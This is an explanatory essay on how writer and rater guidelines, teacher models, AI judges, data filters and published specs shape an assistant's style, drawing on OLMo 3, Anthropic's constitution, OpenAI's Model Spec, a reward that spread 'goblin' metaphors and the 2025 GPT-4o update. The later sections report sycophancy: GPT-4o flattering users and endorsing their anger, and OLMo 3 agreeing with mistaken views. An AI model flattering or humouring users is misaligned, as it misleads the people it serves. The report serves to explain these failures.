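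Raters' tastes predict the direction in which a model's style changes better than they predict its final style. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, RLHF lengthened answers on all three datasets, but the final lengths still depended partly on how long the SFT models' answers were. The demonstrations, and so perhaps the writers' guidelines, therefore help to predict the final style. A forecast based on raters' tastes will also be wrong if engineers correct for those tastes in training.

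### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would pair each of two versions of the writers' guidelines with each of two versions of the raters' guidelines. Version A would ask for a sympathetic opening, plain paragraphs and no closing offer. Version B would ask for an immediate answer, bullet points and a closing offer. Within each version, writers and raters would get the same rules, worded for their own task, so that neither group's guidelines were more specific.

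Different people would do the writing and the rating, unlike in OpenAI's projects. Each version would need several small teams, because a single team's taste would be impossible to separate from the effect of its guidelines. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on disagreement, distinguishes variation due to individuals from variation due to the task, and the analysis would need to make the same distinction.

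All four combinations would start from the same base model and use the same prompts and training settings. Each would need at least five runs with different random seeds, because the results of reinforcement learning vary a good deal. The researchers would name the style features to be measured in advance and include a few that neither version of the guidelines mentions, such as length and exclamation marks.

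For each feature, they would convert its frequency to log-odds and fit

log-odds = average + writers' effect + raters' effect + interaction + team and seed variation

The table gives invented results for closing offers. In this example, the offers appear in 5% of answers after SFT under version A and 80% under version B, and preference optimisation then multiplies or divides the odds of an offer appearing by 6.

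| | Raters told to avoid offers | Raters told to prefer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Writers told to avoid offers | 0.9% | 24% |
| Writers told to add offers | 40% | 96% |

Leaving aside teams and seeds, the writers' guidelines explain 59% of the variance in log-odds here and the raters' guidelines explain 41%. If β were small enough to multiply or divide the odds by 58, as in the earlier example of compliments, the raters' share would rise to 78%. An experiment with a single β could give either answer, depending on the value chosen, so the researchers would need to test at least two values.

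The formula predicts no interaction on this scale if the reward model learns both preferences equally well. It may not, because raters see a difference in fewer than one pair in ten when offers appear in 5% of answers, compared with about one in three when they appear in 80%. An interaction would show how much the writers' guidelines limit what raters can teach.

Researchers could also use the same models to test how well people predict style from each document. One group of forecasters would read only the writers' guidelines, another only the raters' guidelines, and a third only a summary of what raters are known to like. Each group would estimate how often the finished models show each feature, and the most useful document would be the one whose readers had the smallest average error. The third group might well predict length best while the first predicts openings best, so the answer could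 differ by feature.

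## What happens when models write the demonstrations and supply the rewards?

When models write the demonstrations and score the answers, an assistant's style depends less on instructions to human workers and more on the habits of the models that made its data. The two kinds of data also mix, because a company can reuse one model's rewarded answers as demonstrations for the next. A habit that began as a side effect of a reward can then look like something the model learned by imitation. OpenAI has traced one such habit, a fondness for goblins, in unusual detail.

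Researchers use the term "teacher" for a model that writes demonstrations for another model. Models can also judge pairs of answers in place of human raters, or score single answers against a written principle or a rubric (a list of criteria). Developers can use those scores directly as the reward.

### The models behind OLMo 3

The Allen Institute trained OLMo 3 using teacher models, preference pairs and reward scores, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents their sources. For the Think version, QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers on mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for everyday chat. The chat prompts included 6,800 from OpenAssistant, whose volunteers had rules about writing friendly, concise replies. The Institute kept these prompts but had DeepSeek R1 write new answers, so the volunteers' rules for replies no longer affected the demonstrations.

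For OLMo 3 Instruct, the developers replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1. The way GPT-4.1 opens its replies may therefore help explain how OLMo 3 opens its own.

The Instruct version's comparisons also came from models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the roughly 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, a GPT model judged the answers. The last 10,000 cover longer conversations.

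In the Qwen pairs, the larger model's answer is always the preferred one, so DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the smaller model's answer, whether or not people like those differences.

The same text can have opposite effects as a demonstration and as a chosen answer. When the developers fine-tuned an early Think model on Qwen3 32B's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the small model's, the score rose to 72.9. These benchmarks test ability rather than style, but the results show that predicting an answer's effect requires knowing what the developers paired it with as well as who wrote it.

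Pairs made this way strongly favoured long answers, because larger models write longer answers and GPT judges tend to prefer longer answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers therefore kept only chat pairs and longer conversations in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The chosen answer could still be the longer one in every pair, but the trained model's replies became much shorter.

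The model that gave shorter answers did worse on mathematics tests, but the developers almost always preferred it in informal trials they call "vibe tests". They chose usability over higher scores. Human taste still influenced the length of OLMo's answers, through a filter and a choice between finished models, but guidelines for raters would not have recorded that taste.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found another side effect in OLMo 3, which went along with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO, although the training data were neutral on such agreement. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

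In the last stage, reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored the quality of answers to general chat prompts from 0 to 1. These prompts made up about 29% of the Instruct version's total, and automatic checks covered most of the rest. The developers also removed the penalty for diverging from the reference model, which amounts to setting β to zero. Limits on the size of each update and the length of training still restricted how much the model could change.

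### What the filters take out

Some of the clearest decisions about OLMo's style are in its data filters. The developers removed demonstrations that mentioned other AI companies or were too repetitive, and they cut back on prompts that were just greetings. For the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, because these were associated with answers that began "As an AI language model...". The public guidelines for human writers don't address that opening, but a filter could make it less common.

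When filtering the comparisons for the Think version, the developers removed chosen answers in which a model identified itself as another company's product, but did not filter the rejected answers. If such a phrase appears only in rejected answers, DPO directly lowers its probability, which training on demonstrations can't do.

Filters remove only the patterns that somebody has noticed. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert gives "Certainly" as an example of a word that developers remove from training data. He also says that the leading companies do a lot of this kind of work, but public research has hardly explored it.

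### One document for both kinds of data

Anthropic has used written principles to produce both demonstrations and comparisons since 2022. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the rewritten answers serve as demonstrations. The model also uses the principles to judge pairs of answers.

Character training, which Anthropic added with Claude 3 in 2024, applies a similar method to personality. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic says she writes a description of a trait, and the model invents questions people might ask where the trait matters. The model then answers them and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. For warmth, it might invent our pupil's question, write several replies and put the kindest one first. Askell says this works "without any human data", although people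 still write the traits and Anthropic's researchers check how each one changes the model.

In late 2025, a researcher got Claude to reproduce long passages of an unpublished "soul document" about its character. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. In January 2026, the company published a full constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution to make synthetic data and to rank responses.

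If the writers and the raters both follow one document, it is more useful to ask how much detail about style the document contains than whose instructions better predict style. The soul document mentions warmth and a curiosity that delights in ideas, so a reader could guess that Claude will be kind to our pupil, but not whether it will use bullet points.

Lambert helped build an open version of character training, with handwritten constitutions for several personas. The method uses DPO on pairs of answers and SFT on texts in which the model reflects on its own character. When asked where to buy steroids, the ordinary Llama 3.1 says only that it can't help. The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring version gently suggests healthier approaches. All three refuse, so the training changed only the manner of the refusal here.

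The trained personas also held up better than prompted ones when the researchers told the models to break character. A trait trained into the weights may therefore survive instructions that would override a trait set by a prompt.

### The Model Spec loses its style rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Lambert contrasts it with Anthropic's 2022 constitution, which was used in training and didn't necessarily describe how the resulting model was meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is mainly for people to read.

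The Spec used to include a good deal about style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the announcement of the February 2025 version, describes one section on a warm and empathetic default manner and another on formatting, including "neat bullet points". Even then, rules about tone and style were weak defaults that a model could depart from if the context suggested it, without an explicit request.

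The Spec's examples may be as informative as its rules, because OpenAI says they also demonstrate the desired style. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer says this takes careful planning, then continues, "Here's a structured business plan to guide you". The example is meant to discourage moralising, but it also shows a stock opening and an organised layout.

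OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of the style rules and is testing new ways to teach the values.

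Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI treated material on kindness, curiosity and love for humanity as style guidance and cut it back. He considers these matters of character and would have given them more prominence. The disagreement also affects predictions about a model's style, since a model that is curious about its user will probably ask more questions and end its replies differently.

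Models can keep a behaviour after the rule for it is removed from the Spec. An earlier version required models to show their working before answering hard calculations, which OpenAI says they now learn to do through reinforcement learning anyway. Someone comparing versions could notice that the rule is gone and wrongly expect the behaviour to be gone too. They could just as easily see a new rule and wrongly assume that models already follow it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, and it says that current models don't yet fully follow the document.

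### How goblins reached GPT-5.5

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

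The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, usually as metaphors, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI has published contains an instruction to use playful language but no mention of creatures.

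OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were in any dataset.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions in both kinds of response through training. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a much lower level without it.

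Rewarding a playful style in one setting can change a model's style in all of them, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The formula for preference optimisation doesn't predict this, since it treats each prompt separately.

The habit then spread from the rewards to the demonstrations. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers for SFT, and when it searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality.

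Invented numbers show how this can build up. Suppose goblins appear in one answer in 1,000, and a reward multiplies their odds by 5. The first model then mentions them in about 0.5% of its answers. If all of the next model's demonstrations come from the first model's answers, it starts at 0.5%, and the same reward takes it to 2.4%. A third model reaches 11%. As with repeated rounds of preference optimisation, each model is penalised only for straying from its own starting point. Removing the reward after the first model would stop the growth, but the next model would still copy the 0.5% rate.

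How much the demonstrations contributed in GPT-5.5's case is unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published the number of creature examples or trained a version without them. GPT-5.5 had also started training before the company found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

Even so, the case shows that comparing a model's checkpoints can reveal where a habit enters that model but not where the habit began. Someone with GPT-5.5's checkpoints might well find the goblin habit after SFT and credit the demonstrations, when a reward had created it in an earlier model. Many of OLMo 3's distinctive habits also appear at SFT. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the demonstrations used there, and OpenAI usually trains its models with reinforcement learning, so some of the habits OLMo imitated may have come from OpenAI's rewards.

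To get rid of the goblins, OpenAI had to both remove the reward and filter out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the prompt that developers' tools send with each request.

### Thumbs up for flattery

A year before the goblin report, a change in rewards had altered ChatGPT's tone much more seriously. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

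OpenAI's usual procedure starts with SFT on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". Reinforcement learning follows, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In simplified form, the total reward is

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where each r is one signal's score and each w is the weight that engineers give it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' feedback probably made the shift worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

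A small change in the reward signals' weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an SFT model flatters users in 20% of its answers. The primary signal scores flattering answers 0.3 points lower than others, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 points higher. With β at 0.1, training on the primary signal alone cuts flattery to about 1%. With each signal at half weight, flattering answers score 0.1 points higher overall, and flattery rises to about 40%. In this invented example, the tone changes even though the demonstrations and both signals stay the same.

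The real update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI says each change looked beneficial when tested alone. Its explanation is an "early assessment", and it hasn't said whether the demonstrations changed too. The account therefore supports the view that rewards can shift a tone after SFT has set it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so someone reading it would not have expected GPT‑4o to become sycophantic. Guidelines for raters would not have helped predict this either, because the people rating responses were ordinary users, who had none. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of users at 500 million a week.

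The best warning came from expert testers who had used the model. Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

### What to read now

To predict an assistant's style, an outsider now needs different documents from the guidelines for human workers, and some of the best evidence comes from sources other than documents.

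| Source | What it helps to predict | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification or constitution | Intended tone, and the manner of refusals | Most details of layout and wording, and whether training achieved the intention |
| Judge prompts and rubrics | Qualities that earn a reward | The judge's own tastes, such as length, and the weight of each reward |
| Data filters | Phrases that should become rare, and limits on length | Habits that nobody noticed |
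| The teacher model's answers | Openings, closings, wording and layout after SFT | What later training will change |
| The system prompt | Late corrections, such as a ban on goblins | Habits already in the weights |

For OLMo 3, an outsider could test these sources with a single question, such as how to make friends at a new school. If they asked GPT-4.1 this 50 times, the share of replies with bullet points or a closing offer of more help would forecast how often the SFT model uses them. The difference between the two Qwen models' answers would suggest which way half of the DPO data will push those habits. The developers have published the prompts for their Qwen judge, so an outsider could also give it two replies that differ only in the closing offer and see which it scores higher.

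That isn't possible for Claude or ChatGPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish their general principles but not a full list of their judge prompts, filters, teacher models and reward weights. Lambert points out that outsiders also can't check how hard a company tries to make a model follow its published principles.

The current model's answers may be the best available guide to the next model's style, because the developer may use them to train it. For example, counting references to goblins in GPT-5.4's answers would have predicted GPT-5.5's most common metaphors better than reading the Model Spec.
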